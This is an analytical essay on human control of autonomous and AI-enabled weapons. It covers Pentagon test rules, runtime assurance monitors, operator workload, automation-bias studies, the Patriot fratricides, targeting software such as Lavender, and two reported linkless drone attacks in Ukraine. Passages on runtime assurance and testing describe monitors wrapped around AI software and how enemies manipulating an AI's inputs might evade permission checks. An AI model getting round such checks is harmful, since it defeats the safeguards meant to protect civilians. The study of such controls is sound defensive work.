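The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for testing how AI-enabled and autonomous systems perform under realistic conditions, including how well they survive attack. It requires testers to combine live trials with simulation to explore failures safely and learn how well a system works in "degraded states". Test plans must account for conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits. Testers must also support monitoring of systems already in service, including the ability to disengage them or return them to safer modes when they perform badly.

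The manual sets no conditions for leaving a safer mode. Testers could therefore follow it and confirm that a drone stops attacking when jammed, without checking what the drone does during a two-second gap in the jamming. Oktenli points out that the manual has no standard measure of what a weapon is permitted to do over time. Adding one would be a modest change, since testers already have to examine degraded states and could record when each permission ended and returned.

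The manual mentions "cognitive electronic attack" (electronic attack that uses AI to adapt) only as an example, so Oktenli somewhat overstates when he describes it as directing tests to include such attacks. The manual does require tests against attempts to deceive an AI system or corrupt its data. It excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and generative AI until test methods mature, so its procedures don't yet cover some of the software that developers may most want to use.

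The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends a way to enforce permissions called "runtime assurance", in which a simpler, predictable program surrounds the autonomous software, monitors it and can force it into a safe condition. This fits Oktenli's argument in June that the permission check should sit outside the AI, where an enemy who manipulates the AI's inputs can't so easily get around it. The guidebook warns that it is a significant challenge to define the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior and to check it in real time.

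The Department of War's official list of policies, *DoW Issuances*, still included the manual in July 2026. But the office that issued it and oversees the tests has lost much of its staff. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 employees to 46 and ended its contractor support. Hegseth said that the office had duplicated other work and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Recovery rules would give the remaining staff more work, because testers would have to try many patterns of interference rather than only switching a jammer on.

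### Whether any fielded weapon follows such rules

No fielded weapon is publicly known to gain and lose permissions in the way Oktenli proposes. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to the American military research agency DARPA, makes the stronger claim that no fielded system continuously adjusts its authority to match how far its sensors can be trusted. That is hard to verify because militaries rarely publish the logic of their weapons' software. Oktenli also has an interest in the claim, having filed provisional patents on such systems.

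The evidence that such rules work comes mostly from Oktenli's own simulations. In 350 runs with hostile interference, Oktenli's system took unsafe actions 3.4 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for a Simplex design and 42.3 percent for a system with a single threshold. Oktenli proposed repeating the comparison on a small rover built from $484 of parts, in 75 runs that included blocked sensors, phantom obstacles and lost communications. An action would count as unsafe if it exceeded the speed or turning limit for the rover's current level of authority. These trials could show whether the rover keeps to its limits under interference, but not whether a weapon would regain permission to attack at the right time, because the rover has no targets.

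## Human judgement under speed and workload

When a jammed drone regains its link, its operator can again approve or refuse an attack, but may have little real control over the decision. If the operator has ten seconds and one blurry photograph to judge by, and 19 other drones also need a decision, the attack will depend almost entirely on the software's assessment, even though a person approves it.

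Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that people must understand and influence an attack enough to be accountable for it. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), who mostly work at the US Army's research laboratory, trace it to two premises: that machines shouldn't apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a button on a computer's cue, without clearly understanding the situation, doesn't have enough control.

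### Conditions for a real decision

An operator who approves attacks needs:

- time to look at the evidence, and to catch up on events if the request comes without warning;
- information about the target and its surroundings, preferably including some that doesn't come from the software making the request;
- an understanding of how the software works and what it tends to get wrong;
- freedom to refuse, which means that saying no has a safe result and doesn't damage the operator's career.

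Without these, formal control can turn the operator into a scapegoat, as van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues warn in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). Their example is an autonomous car that suddenly hands control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver has no time to use that control but gets the blame for the crash. Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact.

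Understanding is probably the hardest condition to check. Madison and colleagues describe how American commanders check it in a confirmation briefing, where subordinates restate the mission and explain how they plan to carry it out, and the commander corrects any misunderstanding. But an operator who sees a box around a truck with "94%" beside it gets very little explanation, and may have no way to ask what the other 6 percent could be.

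### Twenty drones and one operator

Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones. Each sends six approval requests an hour, and a proper review takes 60 seconds. The operator receives 120 requests an hour, which would take two hours to review. After the first hour, 60 requests are still waiting. To keep up, the operator has to halve the time spent on each request or answer half of them without review.

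One person could in principle handle 10 drones, but only by never looking away and only if the requests arrived at perfectly even intervals. If they arrive at random, the average wait before a review begins is

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where s is the length of a review and ρ is the share of the operator's time that reviews take up. With five drones, ρ is 0.5 and the average wait is 30 seconds. With eight it is two minutes, in which a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour travels 2 kilometers. With nine it is four and a half minutes.

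Requests also tend to arrive together, because the same events trigger them. If all 20 drones spot a convoy at once, the last request waits 19 minutes. Three operators could share the work, each spending 40 minutes an hour on reviews, but one reason to buy autonomous drones is to need fewer people. A legal minimum of human involvement, such as the one proposed in the United States, would achieve little unless it also limited how many requests a person may handle.

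### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot, an American air defense system, can detect, classify and fire at missiles largely by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On March 23, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the Patriot's. The battery's crew saw the symbol for an incoming missile. They checked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired believing they were defending themselves.

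The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, found that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that the Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the air traffic. The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. If they had waited to fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

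On April 2, 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq after the system mistook it for a ballistic missile. A report released in 2005 by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. This suited the heavy missile attacks the designers had expected, but in Iraq there were few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights.

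That imbalance matters even if the software is very accurate. Suppose an enemy fires 10 missiles during a war in which friendly aircraft make 10,000 flights. If the software detects every missile but mistakes one flight in a thousand for a missile, it will raise 10 false alarms, and half its missile warnings will be wrong. A crew that knows only that the software is right about 99.9 percent of flights will greatly overestimate the chance that a warning is correct.

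The crew that shot down the Tornado had formal authority to hold fire but lacked time and an independent source of information. A general rule to distrust the machine, however, would have made things worse in other cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

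### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Its measured strength varies enormously between experiments.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a very strong tendency to overtrust AI advice in a simulated drone campaign. Participants saw eight aerial images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before choosing whether to fire a missile.

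When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67 percent of the time in the second (423 participants). Their initial answers were right in 72 percent of trials in the first experiment and 65 percent in the second, but accuracy was only 54 and 41 percent when the robot disagreed. The robot had told them beforehand that it could make mistakes.

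The participants never found out which answers were right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was guessing. In the second experiment they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. They weren't necessarily careless, since it makes sense to defer to someone who is better at a task than you are. Their mistake was to believe the robot was better without any evidence.

Kahn and colleagues found a much weaker effect among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

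In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages seem to include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make excessive distrust the larger problem. That figure looks inflated. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easier trials with AI advice. The paper analyzes 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and to count keeping a correct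 answer as rejecting the advice.

In the easier aircraft rounds, the cadets could check the AI's advice against the picture, but participants in Holbrook's drone simulation had to rely on their memory of a symbol that had disappeared. An operator who sees a clear image of the radar truck is closer to the cadets' situation, while one who sees only a classification, as the Patriot crew did, is closer to that of Holbrook's participants.

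It is less clear that military training explains the cadets' results. They volunteered for the survey, knew more about AI than the public sample and took part in 2025, three years after the public. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study that gave 9,000 adults the same task, found that automation bias was most common among people with a little knowledge of AI, and that people with almost none leaned slightly toward distrust.

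Expertise may reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to check anything. But expertise doesn't always prevent the bias. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 percent, and that of inexperienced ones from 80 to 20 percent.

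A very reliable system may be harder to supervise than a less reliable one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has approved 200 correct requests in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

### What time pressure changes

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed pairs of faces to 129 people for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's answer and then answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

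The system's help raised average accuracy from 65 to 79 percent, but participants would have done better to accept all its answers. They changed their minds more often when they saw the faces for only 2 seconds. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44 percent after a 2-second view and 31 percent after a 10-second view. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and the system made only two mistakes in each condition, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether hurrying makes people miss more errors.

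Other studies offer similar but inconclusive evidence. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of people assessing tissue samples, an index of reliance on AI advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* examined how people handled problems that automation had missed. Participants were 1.75 times less likely to resolve such a problem for each point their workload rose above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely for a similar rise in fatigue.

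Having people reach their own view before they see the machine's is a popular safeguard, but it may not be enough. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation first, which helped in a study of meal planning. Yet in both their experiments and Hua's, many participants abandoned an answer they had already committed to. Operators could also be required to point to what in the image supports changing their mind.

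In Hua's results, the system did better alone, but that isn't enough reason to remove the person from attack decisions, because preventing a valid attack has very different consequences from making a wrongful one. An operator who can only refuse a drone's proposed attacks may block valid ones, but can't add to the wrongful attacks the drone would have made alone, even if the operator is worse at recognizing trucks. This advantage disappears if developers accept less accurate software because they expect the operator to catch its errors.

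### Freedom to refuse

In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues tested what happens when software narrows a person's choices. Their 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI made six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the group. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

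Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, while those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. Participants with one option also made the best decisions in the earlier rounds, because the AI never removed the correct action. Restricting people to two or four options did not significantly improve their decisions.

People rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a "pseudo-choice" because doing nothing couldn't save the drone. Refusing an attack is more useful because the truck survives. But refusal can also become a pseudo-choice if the drone repeats the request every ten seconds until someone approves it, or if commanders treat every refusal as a failure to be explained.

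A designer could also exploit the finding by giving an operator two options, "attack now" and "attack in 30 seconds". The operator might feel fully responsible, though neither option spares the target.

### Measuring a person's share

Feelings of responsibility are a poor measure of influence. Two engineers at Tel Aviv University proposed a more direct one, the responsibility quantification or ResQu model. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once you know what the machine concluded. For a weapon whose software classifies objects and whose operator has the final say, the formula is

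Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is whether an attack happens and Y is the software's classification. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z left when Y is known. The result ranges from 0, where the software's output fully determines the outcome, to 1, where the output makes no difference to it.

Suppose software examines 100 vehicles and labels 20 of them as radars. The operator attacks 18 of those 20, and also 2 of the other 80. Overall, the operator attacks 20 percent of the vehicles, so H(Z) is 0.72 bits. The operator attacks 90 percent of the vehicles labeled as radars, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and 2.5 percent of the rest, which leaves 0.17 bits. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.17 = 0.23 bits, and the operator's share is 0.23 / 0.72, or about 32 percent. If the operator had attacked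 exactly the 20 labeled vehicles, the share would be zero.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to an imaginary autonomous weapon, assuming a rational operator who knows how accurate the software is. When the software was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from look-alikes, the operator's share fell below 20 percent. When it was three times as good, the share was close to zero. The results were the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it, but the model ignores time, which is often the difference between the two in practice.

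*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) then tested the predictions on 60 students, who played factory inspectors judging whether rectangles were too long. A system helped them by showing a red or green light. The experiment varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was.

| Student's accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
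|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly close except when students who were weak inspectors had a good system. These students contributed almost four times as much as they should have because they overestimated themselves, and they would have scored better by following the light. They trusted the machine too little, the opposite of automation bias, even though they got feedback after every trial.

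The model is an odd measure of human control because it measures how much a person changed the outcomes, and so can't show whether that person would have stopped a mistake that never came up. An operator who ignores the software and flips a coin gets a share of 100 percent. An operator who studies every image and agrees each time because the software is right gets zero, the same as one who approves everything unseen.

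This version of the formula also covers only the operator and the machine. If a commander has already limited the drone to one photographed truck, most of the human influence came before the software classified anything, and the formula doesn't count it.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two measures for inquiries into a single event. One is how much a person's own information shaped their view of the situation, and the other is how reasonable their action was, given what they knew. In a case like the Tornado, a crew that gets nearly all its information from the computer contributes little to the identification, but investigators can still ask whether it was reasonable to fire.

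### Designs for sharing the work

Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research organization TNO, describe several ways to divide a task between people and machines so that people make the moral decisions. The table applies four of them to the attack on the radar truck.

| Design | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person watches and takes over | The drone flies itself until the operator notices something that calls for judgment, such as a bus | The operator has to notice it, possibly among 20 video feeds |
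| The machine recognizes the problem and asks | Software detects the bus and hands the decision to the operator | It won't ask about things it fails to recognize |
| People decide beforehand | The order forbids an attack if anyone is near the truck | The situation may change in ways that nobody foresaw |
| People decide beforehand and check at the end | The order sets the limits, and an operator looks once more before the attack | The last check needs a link and enough time |

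Van Diggelen and colleagues didn't test these designs against one another, but they did run a virtual reality trial in which eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a search and rescue mission, accompanied by unarmed robot dogs. Some soldiers said that human control was important but shouldn't require them to approve many of a robot's activities. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. Because the trial had only eight participants and no comparison group, it is more useful for suggesting ideas than for testing them.

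The researchers concluded that decisions made beforehand could reduce the burden, and the earlier arithmetic supports this. If limits in the order settle nine out of ten questions before launch, 20 drones send 12 requests an hour instead of 120. The operator could spend three minutes on each and have 24 minutes left. Combining advance limits with a final check therefore looks like the best of the four designs, as long as the drone holds fire when nobody answers.

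### When a machine writes the target list

Deciding in advance gives people more time, but this helps only if they use it to choose the target. An order to disable the radar truck in this morning's photograph names one target and leaves very little to the drone. But software may have picked that photograph out of 4,000, labeled the truck, estimated the risk to civilians and put the truck at the top of a list. If an officer simply copies the top entry into the order, the task is closed-ended, but the software chose the target.

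Kahn and colleagues describe the spread of this kind of software. The American Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and helps identify targets. Using it, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

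Those 20 people may do the work of 2,000, but they can't give each target as much thought as 2,000 people could. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 proposed targets would take them 500 hours, or 25 hours apiece without a break. Software can save a great deal of time on merging data and drawing maps, but the time for checking whether a building is still a barracks also shrinks unless commanders deliberately protect it.

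The best-known dispute is about Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published accounts by Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants and reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify independently that each target was lawful. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the 20-second figure was probably incorrect and the results reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

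If they are right, the most important human decision was where to set that level, and a commander could make it once for a whole list. When a commander accepts any name that is at least 90 percent likely to be correct, a list of 1,000 names that only just qualify would include about 100 people who don't belong on it. The commander has accepted those errors in general without considering any of the 100 people. Someone still has to examine each name, but the experiments above suggest that a reviewer who can't check a recommendation against independent evidence will often accept it.

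Militaries could detect cursory reviews more easily by recording who or what first proposed each target, what evidence the reviewer opened and how often reviewers rejected targets. A low rejection rate would be ambiguous, because reviewers who approve 1,000 proposals in a row may have excellent software or may have stopped checking. Commanders could find out which by planting known errors in reviewers' target lists during exercises.

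## Two drone attacks in Ukraine made without a link to an operator

A reviewer can catch a wrong target only while someone can still stop the attack. Apparently nobody could stop two attacks in Ukraine, one in 2024 and one in July 2026, because the drones had no link to an operator. In 2024, Ukrainian drones reportedly flew to an area near the front, attacked whatever they found there, and killed Russian soldiers. In 2026, Russian operators seem to have chosen a particular gas station and left only the exact aim point to software, yet the drone killed three civilians.

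### The test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar

On June 10, 2026, New Scientist reported the Ukrainian attack, which had happened about two years earlier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes him as a professional gamer and wealthy game entrepreneur who now works with a drone startup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), he told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had gone to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in "Terminator Mode", in which they searched for targets and attacked by themselves.

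The drones sent back no video and nobody could contact them. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. In the longer quotation in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, he limited this to everything found "in this particular area".

The drones can't have attacked literally "everything", since that would include trees. Their software must have had a target profile, and the results suggest that it covered at least people and vehicles. Without knowing what the profile contained, we can't tell whether the drones would have spared a medic, a soldier trying to surrender or a villager.

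It is also unclear when the mode came on. Tom's Hardware describes drones that flew to the front with it already on, while in Smith's account they switched to it after launch. If a person switched it on over a working link, they might have been able to look at the area first.

Nobody watched the attacks. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck." This inspection is weak evidence of what killed the soldiers. Both armies were fighting over Chasiv Yar, so artillery or another drone could have killed them before or after the quadcopters arrived. The pilots would also have missed any wounded people who had left or been carried away.

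The count also fits poorly with the claim that everything in the area would be dead. Ten drones account for about three known targets. Some of the other drones may have hit the same truck, but they may also have crashed, missed, found nothing or hit something the pilots didn't recognize.

Nearly all of this comes from Kokhanovskyy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024 and notes that the Ukrainian government hasn't confirmed it. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, presents it as an arms manufacturer's claim. Kokhanovskyy sells drones and could benefit from a reputation for advanced ones, but he was also admitting to something that Ukraine's official policy forbids, which makes it somewhat less likely that he invented the whole story. The test probably took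 place in some form, but the death toll is much less certain.

Kokhanovskyy says that his company hasn't repeated the test. One academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown that keeping humans in the loop works better militarily. That is possible, but the company might also have stopped because of the official ban, or because terminal guidance gave it most of the benefit while a pilot still chose the target. But former defense minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine's forces are testing AI that selects targets by itself in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026).

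### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of July 6, 2026, a Russian drone exploded at or near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometers from the front. That evening, Шподарева (2026) relayed the first official statements in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. The regional governor said the drone had hit the station's grounds and damaged cars. The emergency service counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy.

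A third person died later. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

The first statements didn't mention AI. Seven weeks later, the New York Times published an investigation based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and the specialists who had examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes their account. Operators sent the drone toward a specific gas station, where software trained to recognize propane tanks was to select the final target.

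The drone never reached them. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), it failed to get around an apartment building, crashed into a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. The governor gave a different point of impact, though both accounts could be roughly right if the wall stood beside the station.

The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia makes in large numbers. Ukraine says Russia has been testing AI versions over the city since May. The table lists the evidence that this drone flew without an operator.

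| What Ukrainian investigators reported | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals | Nobody could steer the drone or call it off | It could have flown to coordinates that someone had entered beforehand |
| The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted | No pilot was watching live video by radio | A silent drone could still receive commands, if it had an antenna |
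| Wrecks contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer used in robots | The drones could analyze images on board | The computer might only have handled navigation |
| The computer held images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by comparing them with its camera's view | How it selected targets |
| Its code showed which types of object to attack | Software could select an aim point | What the software had identified before the crash |

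DroneXL argues that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for such a computer, but it might need one to cope with jammed satellite navigation, because comparing camera images with stored maps takes a good deal of computing. The code is much better evidence, though the published accounts don't make clear whether investigators read it from the drone that killed the three people or from another one.

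Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wrecks of two other drones, but Meduza notes that the wreck of the drone that killed the civilians doesn't appear in the newspaper's article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own but couldn't confirm what they had done. Almost all the other evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Ukraine could settle much of the doubt by giving an outside laboratory a copy of the code.

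Reports of similar drones give some independent support to the general picture. Three days before the attack, the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov described a Molniya that carried only a camera and a computer. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down a similar one, which also had a circuit meant to destroy it before anyone could examine it. Beskrestnov advises Ukraine's government, so his observation is separate but not neutral.

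Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link may leave few logs or videos, which makes it harder to check whether an attack was lawful. The Zaporizhzhia investigators could at least read what the software was programmed to detect, but to find out why the drone failed to get around the building, they would also need its last camera images and steering commands.

### Who chose the target

Journalists described the attack in ways that seem to conflict. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, wrote that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Katola (2026) attributed the choice to the drone in the headline *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*. The Ukrainian outlet ZN.UA, in its summary of *Повністю автономний дрон-вбивця випробувано в Україні*, goes further and attributes the decision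 to strike the gas station to the computer, not a person. But The Insider and Meduza, summarizing the same investigation, report that people chose the station.

Most of the disagreement disappears if "target" can mean either the site or the aim point. People apparently chose the gas station, and software was supposed to choose a tank there. Nobody could intervene during the final approach. It is therefore fair to write both that humans chose what to attack and that no human was in the loop at the end.

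The claim that the computer chose the station is harder to defend. In the detailed accounts, operators selected the station and the drone crashed before it reached the tanks. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, makes the same mistake when it describes a drone that "independently selected and struck a gas station".

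Other attacks also suggest that people chose the sites. Beskrestnov told an interviewer that Russian forces used AI-driven drones against gas stations in Kharkiv in May, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). PBS's *Ukraine hit a Russian oil refinery for the second time* describes a night of attacks on five stations in the Dnipropetrovsk region that killed a woman. In Zaporizhzhia, the acting mayor counted 54 hits on gas stations in the 24 days to July 27. A campaign across three regions almost certainly reflects orders, whether or not most of the drones had any AI.

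Formal definitions don't settle whether the Zaporizhzhia drone was an autonomous weapon. A drone that picks a tank within a chosen gas station would be semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's reasoning about the CBU-105, whose munitions pick vehicles within a chosen group. Under Scharre and Horowitz's definition, the answer depends on whether the "specific target" is the station or the tank.

The choice of aim point mattered, since hitting a propane tank could do far more damage than hitting an empty parking space. But the drone crashed before reaching its target, so the three people would probably have died even if a person had marked a particular tank on a photograph before launch.

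### The restrictions compared

Neither military has published the orders for these attacks, so the table relies on the accounts above.

| | Test in 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A set area near the front, of unknown size | One gas station |
| Target class | Anything the software detected, including at least people and vehicles | Probably propane tanks |
| End state | None reported beyond destroying whatever was there | None reported; presumably damage to the station |
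| Time limit | None reported, though the batteries would have run out | None reported, though the drone's power would have run out |
| Ability to abort | None once the drones were in autonomous mode | None after launch, if the drone had no antenna |
| Knowledge of the result | Pilots inspected the area afterward with other drones | None from the drone itself |

The 2024 test was restricted to an area but not to particular targets, much like the order to "attack anything hostile in the district". Boulanin and colleagues would have objected to it because they hold that weapons that attack people always need some supervision. The Zaporizhzhia attack was restricted in both area and target, closer to an order to disable any radar of one type in a quarry.

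The narrower attack killed three bystanders, and nobody has reported civilian deaths from the broader one. This doesn't show that open-ended tasks are safer, because the quadcopters flew to a battlefield and the Molniya to a city. The evidence is also much weaker for the broader attack. Rescue workers counted the victims in Zaporizhzhia, but the pilots who inspected the test area saw it only from the air, and Kokhanovskyy passed on their conclusions two years later.

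A drone without a link also makes it hard for its own side to learn from mistakes. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defenses, thinks the Russians are looking for faults in the system so they can fix them. To find the faults, they would need another source of information, such as a reconnaissance drone or Ukrainian news. Anyone relying on the governor's first statement would have recorded a hit on the station and might never have learned about the wall.

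### What could have prevented the deaths in Zaporizhzhia

Tighter limits on place and target would have achieved little. The drone was already restricted to one site and one class of object, and it killed people while staying within those limits. A more accurate profile for propane tanks would not have helped at the wall.

Better navigation would have prevented this crash. A piloted drone can also hit a wall, especially if jamming spoils the video, so autonomy may not have caused the failure. Testers could have measured how often the drone failed to avoid buildings and refused to certify it for use in a city. But if the drone had flown around the apartment building and hit the tanks, it might have killed more people, since there were cars at the station that morning. Better navigation would make the attack more reliable but not necessarily safer for civilians.

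A warhead that stayed inert until the drone had confirmed its target would have protected people better in the crash. The falling drone could still have injured someone, but probably not a dozen people. The 1907 Hague rule on torpedoes is a similar safeguard, since it requires them to become harmless if they miss.

The explosion also happened near people, and the order apparently didn't forbid that. Even with the 50-meter rule from the quarry order, the software could have missed the group sheltering by the wall if it checked only for people near the tanks. Planners would have had to apply the rule to the whole approach, and the software would have had to recognize people who were partly hidden. At a gas station beside an apartment building, such a rule would prevent nearly every daytime attack. A time limit could also have helped by allowing an attack only at an hour when staff had good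 reason to expect the place to be empty.

Most of the attacks on the city's gas stations killed nobody. The acting mayor counted four deaths in the 54 hits. Three of those people died on July 6. УНН's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* (2026) reports a death at another station on July 9, which was probably the fourth. The low average could have misled planners who looked at nothing else, because the risk of each attack depends on who happens to be nearby, and a drone without a link can't receive that information from anyone on the ground.

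An abort command would have given an operator one more brief chance to stop the attack. At 100 kilometers an hour, the drone would cover the last 100 meters before the wall in 3.6 seconds. With the delay of two to three seconds that some pilots in Ukraine experience, the operator would have had about a second to notice the problem and abort. An operator who saw people at the station earlier in the approach would have had longer, but would have aborted only if they wanted to spare those people, and whoever ordered an attack on a gas station in the morning could have expected customers to be there.

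Not sending the drone to the gas station was the only change that would certainly have prevented the deaths. A gas station is normally a civilian object. An army can lawfully attack one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, destroying it offers a definite military advantage, and the attack is proportionate. None of the accounts includes evidence that this station had a military use, and Ukrainian air defense officials told the New York Times that they didn't know why Russia had chosen gas stations for its tests. If the station had no military use, the order was unlawful before the drone took off, even if it specified the target precisely.

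Restricting a machine's task can't correct a decision like the one to target the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, because the people who choose the target also set the restrictions. It does make it easier to work out whom to hold responsible. Lawyers may need new rules for cases in which software picks a victim nobody intended to attack, but here investigators can start with whoever selected the gas station.

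## The arguments for deciding in advance, and the objections

The Russian operators chose the gas station in Zaporizhzhia before launch, and apparently nobody could change the decision afterward. People who favor deciding in advance accept that a machine can end up carrying out a bad decision. They argue that a commander planning an attack has more time and better information than an operator with ten seconds and a blurry photograph, so commanders should make the important decisions before launch and answer for them.

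### The case for fixing the task before launch

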